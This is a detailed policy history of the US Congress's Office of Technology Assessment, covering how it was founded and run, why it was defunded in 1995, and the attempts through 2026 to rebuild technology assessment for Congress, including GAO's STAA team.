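# The US Office of Technology Assessment, its 1995 abolition, and lessons for AI governance

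## What was the Office of Technology Assessment, and how did it work?

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was a small research agency of the US Congress that studied the likely effects of new technologies. Congress authorised it in October 1972, first funded it in November 1973 and closed it in September 1995. OTA's last *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996) counts nearly 750 publications by its staff, including background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. The subjects ranged from nuclear waste to hip fractures, and a 1985 report on information technology research included a case study of artificial intelligence.

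OTA was one of the support agencies, the nonpartisan bodies that work for Congress as a whole rather than for one member or party. Three others still exist. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), called the General Accounting Office until 2004, audits federal programmes. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) answers research requests from members and committees, and the Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills will cost.

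### Why Congress wanted its own advice

In the early 1960s federal spending on research was climbing, and members of Congress relied largely on the executive branch to explain it. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) collects the complaints that followed. Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska objected in 1963 that committees took their expert advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money" if Congress approved a programme. Representative Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House science subcommittee, argued in 1970 that Congress could not remain an equal branch of government while it depended "almost solely on the Executive Branch" for technical information. Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, told the House in 1972 that its members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies."

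Daddario also wanted Congress to foresee pollution and other harmful side effects of industry. His subcommittee brought the phrase "technology assessment" into public use in 1966, and opponents took it to mean regulation. Some called it "technology harassment", and the economist Larry Ruff testified that human societies are too complex for any committee to work out a technology's effects, even those it has already had. Daddario answered that the office would inform Congress but would not regulate anything.

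Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, argues that attacks of this kind pushed the sponsors to sell the office mainly as a counterweight to the executive. A change to its governing board fits that reading. The original bill let the president appoint four members, and Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, calculated that these and the officials already under presidential influence would give the White House seven of the eleven votes. He proposed a board made up only of members of Congress, and the House amended the bill by 29 votes to 19, according to Hahn and Chalk (1972), in *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, a guide that CRS prepared that December. So few members voted that the count is weak evidence of what the whole House thought, but the Senate kept the principle in the final text. The bill passed the House by 256 to 118. Democrats backed it heavily and Republicans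 split 76 to 79, with several Republicans asking why GAO or the Library of Congress could not do the work for less.

### The 1972 design

*The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* (U.S. Congress, 1972) gave OTA the task of providing "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts of the applications of technology". The Act does not define technology assessment further. In practice, this meant identifying a technology's effects, tracing cause and effect where possible, and comparing different ways of reaching the same goal. Hahn and Chalk added that an assessment should cover indirect and delayed consequences, and that it was more than a search for harms and did not decide whether anyone should use the technology.

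The Technology Assessment Board governed the office. It had six senators and six representatives, with three from each party in each chamber, and its chair alternated between the chambers every two years. The Board set policy and appointed the director, who sat on the Board without a vote. The director served a six-year term unless the Board ended it sooner. A separate Advisory Council, which could advise only when the Board asked, included the heads of GAO and CRS and ten members of the public, most of them expected to be eminent in science or engineering.

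A study could begin in three ways. A committee chair could request one, either on their own initiative or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The Board could order one, and so could the director after consulting the Board. Ordinary members of Congress had no right to request a study.

By majority vote, the Board could subpoena witnesses and documents, though it apparently never did, according to *Science and Congress*, a New Atlantis essay on the agency's history. Federal agencies also had to supply information when OTA requested it. The Act barred OTA from operating laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities, so its analysts could demand an agency's data on a device but could not test the device in-house.

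### Trouble in the 1970s, and the repairs

OTA opened in January 1974 with Daddario as its director. Senator Edward Kennedy, the Board's first chairman, proposed its first study, on generic drugs, because drug manufacturers and administration experts had contradicted each other before his health subcommittee. The Board was supposed to consult the Advisory Council before approving any topic, but the Council was not due to meet for another month, and the Board went ahead without it. Kunkle treats the episode as an early sign that outside experts would have little say over the agenda, and links the Council's weakness to the resignation of its chairman, Harold Brown, in 1975.

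Board members were meanwhile placing their own aides on OTA's staff, a practice the political scientist Bruce Bimber described in a 1996 book. In May 1977 Daddario abruptly resigned. A week later a Republican member left the Board, complaining that Kennedy had made it a "one-man operation", and newspapers reported a claim that Kennedy had forced Daddario out to install a long-time aide. Both men denied it, and decades later Daddario told The New Atlantis that he did not recall Kennedy interfering with the agency's work. The alleged takeover remains in dispute, but the patronage is undisputed, and the next director set about ending it.

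That director was Russell Peterson, a chemist and former Republican governor of Delaware. The heads of the national academies had warned him not to take the job without the power to hire and fire. Two senators on the Board, one from each party, resisted giving him that power, and by Peterson's account one of them threatened to cut the budget in half. Peterson replied that he would rather have half the budget and a credible organisation. He got the power, but he lost the next dispute, over a list of long-range topics he had drawn up with advice from more than 5,000 outsiders. The list included population growth, and this angered Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah. Peterson left in early 1979 after less than a year and a half.

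The office still had a poor reputation. At a 1979 hearing, Senator Jim Sasser, who chaired the subcommittee that set OTA's budget, passed on colleagues' complaints that its studies were mediocre, repeated other agencies' work and ended up "in the warehouse gathering dust".

John Gibbons, a physicist, took over that year and stayed until January 1993. *Demand is the Hard Part* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) credits the recovery to the Board's withdrawal from hiring and from picking advisory panels, and to Gibbons's care in avoiding partisan fights. The Board's withdrawal was really Peterson's achievement. Gibbons built on it by stopping the cost overruns, surveying committees every year about what they needed, and, in 1984, standing by a paper on missile defence that the Pentagon wanted withdrawn. OTA now chose its own staff, while Congress still chose most of its topics. Kunkle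 sees a drawback in this arrangement, because OTA ended up answering questions that committees already had instead of providing the early-warning service Daddario had imagined.

### How a study ran

A typical assessment took one to two years. A chart in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* shows that it started with conversations between OTA and committee members and staff, before any formal request. OTA's *The Assessment Process* describes the rest of the procedure. A committee chair sent a request, usually together with the senior minority member. OTA's staff checked whether they had the people for the job and could supply what the committee wanted, and whether interest was broad and bipartisan. The director then took a proposal to the Board, which decided whether to go ahead.

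Next, the project team, usually two to six people, recruited an advisory panel whose members were likely to disagree. For a 1993 study of drug development costs, the panel included economists, activists and drug company officials, with both liberals and conservatives among them. A panel met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. OTA did not ask panels to reach a consensus, and its staff kept responsibility for the conclusions. The National Academies, the other main source of scientific advice to Congress, generally look for a recommendation that all their experts can sign.

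Contractors analysed data and wrote case studies. When Hahn and Chalk sketched the procedure in 1972, they expected a contractor to carry out the assessment and OTA's staff to monitor the work. As the agency matured, its own staff took over most of the research and writing. Outside experts reviewed the draft alongside OTA's staff, the director approved it, and the Board authorised its release. The requesting committee received the full report, every member of Congress received a summary, and the public could buy a copy.

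OTA's own figures for outside help differ. *The Assessment Process* puts the number of panellists and workshop participants at nearly 5,000 a year. OTA's final annual report gives a much lower estimate of at least several hundred a year and as many as 1,500 in some years. Even the lower figure is large for an agency of this size.

The finished report offered a set of policy options and, in principle, left the choice to Congress, but some reports made recommendations. In 1992 Gibbons authorised five staff members to examine 18 full reports, two from each of OTA's nine programmes, and their findings were published internally as the Office of Technology Assessment's *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993). Seven of the 18 contained explicit or implicit recommendations, which the reviewers had not expected. The supposed ban on recommendations turned out to be office folklore, since neither the Act nor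 any Board policy the reviewers could find forbade them. They also judged that seven reports had lapses of objectivity, most of them short of outright advocacy, and that about eight had little or no analysis of the options they listed. Project directors most often said they had come up with options by brainstorming and "sitting and thinking".

Programme managers had picked the 18 reports, so these proportions cannot be generalised to everything OTA published. The reviewers heard no complaint that OTA favoured one party, and nearly everyone they interviewed rated it the best, or close to the best, of the organisations doing such work. Timing drew more criticism. The reviewers put the average time for a full report at 24 months, while Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, give 18. Both are long relative to a two-year Congress.

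### Staff and money

OTA's first appropriation, for fiscal 1974, was $2 million. Its largest in nominal dollars was $21.3 million, for fiscal 1995, its last full year. (The $22 million often given for that year seems to be the amount before Congress took back $0.7 million.) Adjusted for inflation, the Congressional Research Service calculates, the appropriation peaked in fiscal 1992 at $35.1 million in 2019 dollars, compared with $33.4 million in fiscal 1995. A single project cost around half a million dollars.

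From fiscal 1985 Congress capped the permanent staff at 143. Staff counts of about 200 also appear, probably because budget documents began to include contractors in the early 1990s. At the end of 1992 OTA had 131 analysts, about 70 per cent of them with advanced degrees. Many had trained in more than one field. A former employee recalled that recruits with only a science background often left within months, put off by the "messiness of policy".

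### What the reports changed

OTA's study of the polygraph, or lie detector, is the closest example of one of its findings leading to a law. In 1983 a congressional committee asked OTA whether the tests worked. The analysts reviewed existing research, without running experiments, and concluded, as The New Atlantis summarises it, that science did not support using polygraphs to screen personnel for security purposes. In criminal investigations the tests detected lies better than chance, but their error rates could be considerable. In 1988 Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which strictly limits employers' use of the tests.

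The essay describes the law as resting "in no small part" on OTA's findings, but it cites no hearing, committee report or floor speech that connects the two. The five-year gap between the study and the law is a weak objection, because OTA's internal reviewers knew of several laws that had passed about five years after a report and clearly showed its influence. The Supreme Court later cited the study, which confirms its authority among lawyers but doesn't show what persuaded legislators. OTA probably helped bring about the 1988 law, but nobody has measured how much it contributed compared with everything else said about lie detectors in those five years.

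A 1994 study had a faster and more practical result. The Social Security Administration planned to spend more than $1 billion over five years replacing its mainframe computers. OTA's analysts judged the upgrade sound but found that officials had not thought hard enough about how the new machines would improve service. Congress used the report's options to save several hundred million dollars, according to The New Atlantis. That would have funded OTA for more than a decade at its 1995 budget. OTA shares credit for the saving with GAO, which had raised problems with the plan first.

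The 1993 drug study showed that federal health laboratories had no mechanism to protect the public's investment in the drugs they helped to discover. Researchers cited the study widely, and *Science and Congress* calls it a landmark but mentions no law that resulted from it.

Larger claims come from people who were trying to save the agency or mourning its closure. Kennedy wrote in October 1995 that OTA had saved the government its cost "many times over". In a tribute on the day before OTA closed, Amo Houghton, the New York Republican who chaired the Board in its last year, told the House that one climate study had helped Congress evaluate more than 131 pieces of legislation, and that OTA's work on the farm bill had prompted important changes at the Department of Agriculture. These claims may well be true, but Kennedy gave no figures and Houghton named no bill that came out differently because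 of OTA's work.

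## Why did Congress close it in 1995?

Congress closed OTA by refusing to fund it. In November 1994 the Republicans won both chambers for the first time in four decades, and the House Republicans' manifesto, the Contract with America, included pledges to cut Congress's own spending. A handful of conservatives had tried and failed to end OTA's funding in 1993, but now the leadership took up the idea. The Senate Republican Policy Committee favoured closing the office because, as Kunkle quotes it, CRS could probably pick up "a lot of" its duties.

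### The votes

The House Appropriations Committee sent its legislative branch spending bill to the floor in mid-June 1995. The bill cut the accounts it covered by $155 million, or 8.2 per cent, and included no money for OTA. Ron Packard, the California Republican who managed the bill, argued that OTA duplicated other agencies. He told the House on 21 June that CRS had a science division, that GAO had a "science capability", and that "they can do the same thing as OTA."

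The Congressional Record (1995) for that day shows two attempts to save the office. Vic Fazio, a California Democrat who had run the subcommittee before Packard, asked for $18.6 million to keep OTA as it was. Houghton, the Republican who chaired OTA's Board, proposed a smaller substitute. It would cut 50 of about 190 jobs and give CRS an extra $15 million, drawn from the rest of the Library of Congress, to take over OTA's work. The House accepted Houghton's substitute by 228 to 201, then rejected the amended text by 213 to 214. Democrats protested that the chair had closed the vote while two of their members stood in the well of the chamber with their voting cards out.

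The House voted again the next day. Packard warned members that the Speaker, Newt Gingrich, "very strongly does not support this amendment", but it passed by 220 to 204, according to the Congressional Record for 22 June. The Senate then refused to agree to it. The Congressional Research Service's 2020 history says that the transfer "was not passed", but it also quotes a Senate report that correctly says the House had adopted it.

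The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that OTA and CRS differed in purpose, methods and governance, and that a merger would "substantially harm" CRS. It dropped the transfer and left OTA without money to continue. Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, lost a close vote in committee and said he would have won with the proxies of absent members. He tried again on the floor on 20 July with an amendment to give OTA $15 million, paid for by small cuts to GAO and to the accounts for buildings and printing. The Congressional Record lists two Republicans among his co-sponsors, Ted Stevens of Alaska and Orrin Hatch of Utah. Hatch's anger over a population study had helped drive out OTA's second director in 1979.

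Connie Mack, the Florida Republican in charge of the Senate bill, moved to kill the amendment by tabling it. Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat, joined the motion, and the Senate approved it by 54 to 45. House and Senate negotiators agreed on 27 July to close OTA. COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), a newsletter report from a consortium of social science associations, says the negotiators shared Reid's view of OTA as "a luxury". Their agreement provided $6.1 million for an orderly shutdown, including severance pay.

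OTA's staff spent the last weeks finishing what they could. *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995) reports that the director, Roger Herdman, expected to put out 60 to 65 reports that year instead of the usual 50 or so, some of them as photocopies. Other projects were too far from completion, including a study of how to protect against terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. The office closed on 29 September, the last working day of the fiscal year.

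Congress defunded OTA but never repealed the 1972 Act, so it could reopen the office with an appropriation and new appointments to the Board and the Advisory Council.

### A symbolic saving

In his prepared remarks, Packard called the spending bill "an important occasion in a symbolic sense", because Congress was applying to itself the restraint it meant to impose on the rest of the government. OTA cost about 1 per cent of Congress's own budget. Closing it could barely reduce the deficit, but it would show that the new majority was willing to eliminate a whole agency. Packard ended the debate on Houghton's substitute by calling the vote a test of whether there was "a serious commitment to downsizing our own agencies".

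The figures support this reading. By Packard's own count, the bill was about $27 million under its spending ceiling, and Fazio pointed out that the unused money would more than cover what Houghton wanted to spend. Houghton also offered to cut OTA by about a third, while GAO faced a cut of 15 per cent that year and 25 per cent over two years. The negotiators turned down an offer that would have saved money, which makes sense if closing an agency mattered more to them than the amount saved.

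Closing the OTA mostly failed as publicity. The political scientist Bruce Bimber, quoted in The New Atlantis, found that the press tended to treat the closure as short-sighted or as the end of a congressional perk like free ice deliveries.

The majority wanted to abolish something for its symbolic value, but that doesn't explain why it chose OTA. The other support agencies survived the same bill. The Congressional Research Service kept its budget, and the Senate gave the Congressional Budget Office an extra $2.6 million because a new law had just added to its duties.

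### Duplication

Packard's evidence did not justify his confidence that OTA duplicated other agencies' work. In his main speech he named no OTA study that another agency had already done, and he conceded that OTA had "done a good job" with "good, solid professionals". Mack used "duplication" more loosely, to cover anything Congress could learn by asking outside experts. He also complained that OTA had strayed from its subject, citing a report on estimates of national health spending, which he thought had little to do with technology. Kunkle, writing as the threat to OTA emerged, noted that members of Congress had raised the same concern about duplication before OTA existed.

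The agencies sometimes studied the same subjects, such as the Social Security Administration's computers, but they did different kinds of work. A CRS employee who had spent time at OTA told The New Atlantis that at CRS "anything that takes two weeks or so" used to count as a major project. Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican who sat on OTA's Board, defended the office in the Senate. He said that 58 per cent of its staff had doctorates, against 4 per cent at GAO, and that GAO relied on OTA for the scientific parts of its own studies. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) reprints his remarks.

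The strongest evidence against the duplication charge comes from the Senate committee that cut off OTA's funding. The House and Senate committees both wanted OTA closed. The House committee argued that CRS could absorb any OTA work worth keeping, but the Senate committee replied that the two agencies were so different that the attempt would damage CRS.

### Slow reports

OTA's friends and enemies both complained about how long its studies took. Robert Walker, the Pennsylvania Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, said that reports often arrived after Congress had made its decision. He said OTA had no feel for the "legislative rhythm". Herdman admitted that reports sometimes lagged behind bills, but said his staff would testify or write interim reports when a committee asked.

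One such case came up in the House debate. In September 1994, Michael Oxley, an Ohio Republican on OTA's Board, had asked the office what it would cost telephone companies to make new equipment open to legal wiretaps. The industry and the FBI disagreed widely about the figure. By June 1995 he had preliminary results and expected the final report the following month, about ten months after his request. Julie Gorte, a former staff member, defended the longer studies, telling The New Atlantis that OTA worked on "termites in the basement" and not on the "wolf at the door".

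Packard and Mack also attacked OTA for never studying the superconducting super collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas that the government gave up after spending billions on it. Packard said that OTA had refused to study it. Hollings replied, in the Congressional Record for 20 July, that no committee had asked, because the chairmen already favoured the project and did not want a study. Neither man offered documents to support his account. If Hollings was right, the episode shows a weakness in the office, since the Board and the director could have started a study without a committee's request and evidently did not.

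The complaint that OTA was slow was fair, but it was a poor reason to prefer the proposed replacements. Packard and Mack both named the National Academy of Sciences as an alternative, and The New Atlantis found that the Academies regularly took longer than OTA.

### Missile defence and the charge of bias

Accusations of bias began with Senator Edward Kennedy's influence over the office in the 1970s. Donald Lambro, a Washington reporter, wrote in his 1980 book *Fat City* that many OTA studies dealt with Kennedy's special concerns and were "right in line with Kennedy's views". He called them "frequently shoddy, not altogether objective, and often ignored". His complaint fits the years when Board members placed their own aides on the staff, but that practice had ended before the book came out.

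The dispute conservatives remembered longest was over the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", President Reagan's 1983 plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In April 1984 OTA published a background paper by Ashton Carter, a physicist working under contract, on whether lasers and similar weapons in space could shoot down missiles. He concluded that a shield was very unlikely to work as advertised and neither the public nor the government should plan on having one. OTA had not convened its usual advisory panel for the paper or consulted the interested parties. The Pentagon demanded that OTA withdraw it, and experts from the missile-defence programme and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory questioned its technical accuracy.

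Gibbons, then OTA's director, asked three analysts to review the paper. They praised it and told him not to withdraw it, and he let it stand. Their verdict would be more convincing if someone other than Gibbons had chosen them. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, described the three analysts as unsympathetic to strategic defence.

Heritage made that remark in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, a 1984 paper that both praised and criticised the office. The Congressional Research Service quotes from both parts. Heritage thought OTA performed "an important function for Congress" and that its quality controls seemed as careful as those of GAO and the Congressional Budget Office. On missile defence, however, it accused at least one OTA division of putting "the political goal of discrediting SDI" ahead of balanced analysis, and said Carter's paper had disclosed highly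 sensitive information. It wanted Congress to review the office thoroughly, and worried most about work that the Board had neither requested nor reviewed.

OTA returned to the subject twice. A 1985 report was fuller and more balanced but offered supporters of the shield little hope. A third report, in 1988, was about 900 pages long in its classified version and concluded that the system could at best destroy "a modest fraction" of incoming Soviet missiles. Democrats used it to argue for a smaller programme. Senator Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, said that year that OTA had been "obsessed" with proving the initiative wrongheaded almost since Reagan announced it, and called its work on the subject "pernicious and distorted". Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic congressman, took the opposite view in 2016, saying it was clear to OTA that the technology "wouldn't work as claimed,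 so they said so."

Heritage had a sound procedural complaint about the 1984 paper, which skipped the steps that normally exposed OTA's drafts to people who disagreed. But a pessimistic finding is not in itself evidence of bias. Two longer OTA studies reached similar conclusions, which makes it harder to attribute the finding to one author's politics.

The effect on the 1995 votes is harder to trace. Packard did not accuse OTA of bias when he argued for closing it. The New Atlantis says that many leading Republicans thought the office too liberal but "only rarely admitted it publicly", which is hard to check against the public record. Granger Morgan, an engineer who once worked at OTA, told Duffany that the office got into trouble "in part" because of its prominent work on subjects such as Star Wars. But conservatives such as Hatch and Representative Henry Hyde of Illinois tried to save it,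 and Fazio reported that both parties had requested 85 per cent of the previous year's 21 major reports. Gingrich's stated objection was that OTA stood between members and the scientists they should have been talking to directly.

Richard Sclove criticised OTA's objectivity without accusing it of favouring a party. In a later report for the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, he argued that it added to a "misleading impression that public policy analysis can be objective", when analysts make value judgements as soon as they decide which effects to study and how to weigh them. If he is right, a balanced panel would not solve the problem, because its members could agree on a framing that already favoured some interests. Sclove also thought that OTA had never learned to draw on the informed views of ordinary citizens. Former staff members reject the charge that they shut the public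 out, and one called it "outrageous". Sclove's criticism of the method is serious, but nothing suggests that it influenced votes in 1995.

### Too few users

Because ordinary members could not request studies, most of Congress had little contact with OTA. Gibbons told Leary, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." The many new members elected in 1994 were "practically unaware" that OTA existed, according to The New Atlantis.

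In an October 2026 essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Erica Goldman drew a general diagnosis from this. She starts from work by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues at Harvard, who argued that advice shapes decisions only when it is salient, credible and legitimate. Salient advice answers a question the decision-maker has at the time, credible advice is technically sound, and legitimate advice comes from a process that people on different sides accept as fair. The Harvard group also found that "most efforts to enhance one succeed at the expense of the others."

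In Goldman's account, the Board's distance from OTA's work after the 1970s earned the office credibility and legitimacy over most of a decade, but "never salience". She argues that OTA closed because too few members of Congress ever used it.

"Never" is too strong. Oxley urgently needed the answer that his wiretap study gave him, and several committee chairs told the House that they relied on the office. But the debate supports a narrower version of her argument. The Republicans who spoke up for OTA had mostly worked with it, such as Houghton and Oxley from the Board, and William Clinger and Constance Morella, who chaired a committee and a subcommittee that used its reports. Walker is an awkward exception, since he chaired the Science Committee and wanted OTA abolished.

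Morgan put more weight on circumstance. OTA "was small", he wrote in 1995, and "it got lost in the dust of the political stampede" to downsize. On this view, even a well-run office could have been closed simply because it was easy to cut that year. The 1993 attempt to close OTA supports this view, because the office survived with the same narrow circle of users. By 1995 the majority had changed. Still, OTA was not quite "lost", since the House voted on it by name three times and the Senate debated it separately. The outcome was also close, and Mack's motion would have failed if five senators had switched sides.

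Goldman's and Morgan's explanations are compatible if OTA's narrow use made it easy to close and the new majority's search for cuts prompted the closure. Good evidence supports that combination. The evidence that duplication was a real cause is poor, though the charge of duplication gave members a respectable reason to vote for closure. The effect of OTA's slowness is hard to separate from that of low use, because few people read a report that arrives after the vote. Resentment over missile defence is even harder to isolate, because a Republican who had been angry about it since 1984 and a newcomer who had never opened an OTA report could both vote to close the office and say they were saving money.

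## What has Congress tried since?

Since 1995, some supporters of technology assessment in Congress have tried to restore OTA's funding, while others have built up the same kind of work inside GAO. OTA has received no funding since it closed. GAO now has a working team, but its budget depends on political fights that have little to do with technology.

### Asking for the money back

Because the 1972 Act is still in force, supporters needed only an appropriation to revive the office. Rush Holt, a physicist and New Jersey Democrat, repeatedly sought one through budget amendments, without success.

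The best chance to revive OTA came after Democrats won the House in 2018. Cahlink (2019), in *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed*, reported that they had proposed $6 million for OTA in the fiscal 2020 spending bill for Congress. According to Duffany, the Senate removed the money, and the final act left it out. Adjusted for inflation, $6 million was less than a fifth of OTA's last full-year budget, so the revived office would have been far smaller than the old one.

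Mark Takano, a California Democrat, also tried to change the law with a September 2019 bill that would have renamed OTA the Congressional Office of Technology and let any member of Congress request an assessment. The American Institute of Physics' summary of the bill, *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*, also lists faster assessments, safeguards against duplicating GAO and CRS, publication of all final reports, and a programme to bring in outside experts for limited terms. Most of these changes answered complaints members had made about OTA before it closed.

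The bill had 50 Democratic cosponsors and one Republican, Elise Stefanik of New York. Takano reintroduced it in February 2022 with 31 cosponsors and in July 2023 with 11, all of them Democrats. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, led a Senate version in 2019 with Mazie Hirono of Hawaii and joined Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico on another in 2023. Tillis's staff later said he did not plan to sponsor one in the Congress that began in 2025.

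Democrats probably lost less interest in OTA than the falling counts suggest. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats, three times as many as had cosponsored the 2023 bill, signed a letter asking the subcommittee that funds Congress for $6 million for OTA in fiscal 2026. Several had never taken a position on OTA before. But no Republican signed. Republicans, whose majority had closed OTA in 1995, had controlled the House since January 2023 and chaired the subcommittee.

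Granger Morgan, the former OTA engineer, and Jon Peha had predicted in a 2003 book on science advice for Congress that most members probably wouldn't act unless constituents pushed them, because few would see the need themselves. Opponents of the request could also argue, as they could not in 1995, that GAO was already doing its own technology assessments.

### GAO takes up the work

GAO started in 2002 with a pilot study, requested by Congress, on using biometrics such as fingerprints and iris scans to control the country's borders. By early 2020 it had published 16 technology assessments, fewer than one a year. In 2019 it created a dedicated team, Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA), with 49 staff.

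Output then rose quickly. In September 2025 GAO counted close to 40 assessments since 2019, or about six a year. STAA also publishes "Spotlights", short explainers such as a two-page paper on AI agents. Its specialists advise members and their staff directly. In November 2024 it issued its first report from horizon scanning, a search for technologies that may need attention in the coming years. GAO plans to repeat the search annually, looking about ten years ahead.

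Sterling Thomas, GAO's chief scientist, told Duffany that the agency could now meet "almost any congressional S&T need". That is GAO's own assessment, and publication counts cannot confirm it. OTA published far more each year, but its total included background papers and other short work, so the two agencies' figures are not directly comparable. Neither figure measures how often members of Congress used the work.

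GAO's expansion got further than the bills to revive OTA partly because it required less of Congress. GAO already had a budget, a building and a large staff, and it could reorganise without anyone having to defend a new agency on the House floor. STAA's growth also made it harder to argue for reviving OTA. Members who object to duplication can now cite GAO's existing assessments, and OTA's supporters have to explain what a second office would add.

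### Four proposals for reform

Between 2018 and 2020, four groups of writers tried to explain what Congress was missing. Zach Graves and Kevin Kosar argued for reopening OTA in *Bring in the Nerds*, a 2018 study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. They thought Congress had let its expertise shrink as technical questions multiplied, and that OTA's surviving statute gave it a ready way to rebuild. Their paper also showed that reviving OTA had supporters on the right, even though few Republican members of Congress had backed it.

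Congress ordered a review from the National Academy of Public Administration, a congressionally chartered body that advises on how to run government. In 2019, the Academy recommended strengthening GAO and CRS and adding a small Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor, which would coordinate the existing agencies' work and help committees recruit experts. The Academy did not evaluate restoring OTA, so its report supports investing in GAO and CRS but is not evidence that they would serve Congress better than a revived OTA.

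In a report for Harvard's Belfer Center the same year, Grant Tudor and Justin Warner proposed a new agency called the Congressional Futures Office. They argued that Congress had plenty of information but lacked absorptive capacity, the ability of members and staff to find, understand and use expert knowledge. The Academy shared this concern, so it wanted more experts on committee staffs. The two reports differed mainly on whether the remedy required a separate agency.

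Graves and Daniel Schuman proposed a hybrid of the two routes in their 2020 paper. They wanted faster reports, access for rank-and-file members, a stronger director, more economic analysis and more attention to ethics. They also suggested borrowing from technology assessment offices abroad that involve ordinary citizens, which would partly answer Richard Sclove's complaint that OTA never learned to involve them.

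The choice between these plans depends on why Congress makes poor use of expertise. If members lack deep, independent studies, a separate office with its own budget is a reasonable remedy. If they cannot absorb the studies they already get, another office could produce more unread reports, and the money might be better spent on scientists for committee staffs. OTA had a narrow circle of users, which gives some support to the second explanation.

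By 2025 Schuman thought the best course was an independent capability with its own budget line, "closely tied to the needs of members of Congress". GAO's troubles influenced his view as much as OTA's merits did.

### The fight over GAO's budget

In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a bill that would have given GAO $415.4 million for fiscal 2026, according to Defense Daily's *House Appropriations Panel Seeks To Slash GAO funding*. That was 49 per cent less than the $811.9 million GAO was then receiving. The bill would also have ended GAO's power to sue when the White House unlawfully withholds money that Congress has appropriated, according to First Branch Forecast's *Leg Branch Bill Advances in Senate*. GAO had been investigating the administration for withholding such funds, and the White House had made it a target.

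Gene Dodaro, who headed GAO as Comptroller General, warned that the bill would force him to cut staff by 63 per cent. In a letter of 25 June he wrote that GAO would have to stop all work requested by committees and move those employees to studies that the law requires. It would also have to stop giving Congress technical assistance, recall most of the staff it lends to committees, and "curtail investment in our science and technology capabilities". A GAO spokesperson said that STAA would continue. Under Dodaro's plan, though, it would have stopped taking committee requests and giving informal advice, which are much of what makes it useful to members.

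The Senate committee rejected the cut, and its bill kept GAO's funding at $811.9 million (Roll Call, *Appropriators advance Legislative Branch bill without GAO cuts*, 2025). The final law for fiscal 2026 also funded GAO at that level, as part of the package that ended a 43-day government shutdown in November 2025.

House appropriators tried again the next year with a smaller cut. In May 2026 the committee approved $611.9 million for GAO in fiscal 2027, $200 million below the enacted level, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026). The vote was again 34 to 28. By November, Heller's *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (2026) described a bill that would raise GAO's funding by nearly 6 per cent, to roughly $860 million. Congress had still not settled the final amount then, and the government was running on a stopgap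 that expires in December.

GAO's leadership is also unsettled. Schuman warned in 2025 that Dodaro's coming retirement would test whether GAO could stay independent of the White House. By April 2026 an acting Comptroller General, Orice Williams Brown, was presenting the agency's budget request to the Senate.

OTA was a small, separate agency, so Congress could abolish it with a single line in a spending bill. STAA has some protection as part of the much larger GAO, but political opposition to GAO can also threaten it. The House committee's proposed cuts came amid a dispute over GAO's role as a watchdog, and they would have weakened technology assessment whether or not anyone objected to STAA's reports.

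### The biotechnology commission's drafts

In July 2026 a commission that Congress created to study biotechnology and national security published two draft bills that follow the National Academy of Public Administration's approach. One would strengthen the team at GAO, and the other would create the adviser's office that the Academy recommended in 2019, under the same name.

The first draft would write STAA into law. GAO created the team through an internal reorganisation, so a future Comptroller General could dissolve it the same way. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act fact sheet* (2026) says the change would give all congressional offices access to unbiased analysis. Under the commission's draft, *Tech FUTURES Act bill* (2026), the Comptroller General would appoint STAA's director after consulting the relevant committees. Any committee or member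 could ask the team to help analyse a technology assessment or recommendation that the president or an agency had sent to Congress. This is close to what Emilio Daddario wanted in 1970, when he complained that Congress depended on the executive branch for technical information. But the team would perform these duties only as far as its appropriation allowed, so the law would not protect it from another budget cut.

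The companion draft, the commission's *Tech CONNECT Act bill* (2026), would establish the Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor. Congress would choose the adviser from six candidates drawn from CRS and STAA. The commission's *Tech CONNECT Act fact sheet* (2026) describes the office as a "central, nonpartisan hub" for scientific resources and argues that Congress has spent less and less on such advice over three decades. Choosing the adviser from within the existing agencies should help coordination, but it rules out university scientists and engineers with no post at either agency, which is odd for an office meant to widen Congress's access to expertise.

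Neither draft had a sponsor by July. In October, Takano and his allies returned with a bill for a separate office.

### The bill of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 Takano introduced H.R. 10946, the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act. His cosponsors were the Democrats Sean Casten, Bill Foster and Don Beyer and the California Republican Jay Obernolte. Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) gives the sponsors' case, which rests on AI, fusion energy and biotechnology. Obernolte, the first Republican to back one of Takano's bills since Stefanik in 2019, said better advice would help Congress legislate "without unnecessarily hindering innovation".

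*Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) describes a bill that would turn OTA into the Congressional Office of Technology. The office would report on scientific and technical trends "of national importance" and would have to answer questions within two weeks. Its staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities, industry or research groups, for up to a year each. It would coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid repeating their work. The bill specifies no funding.

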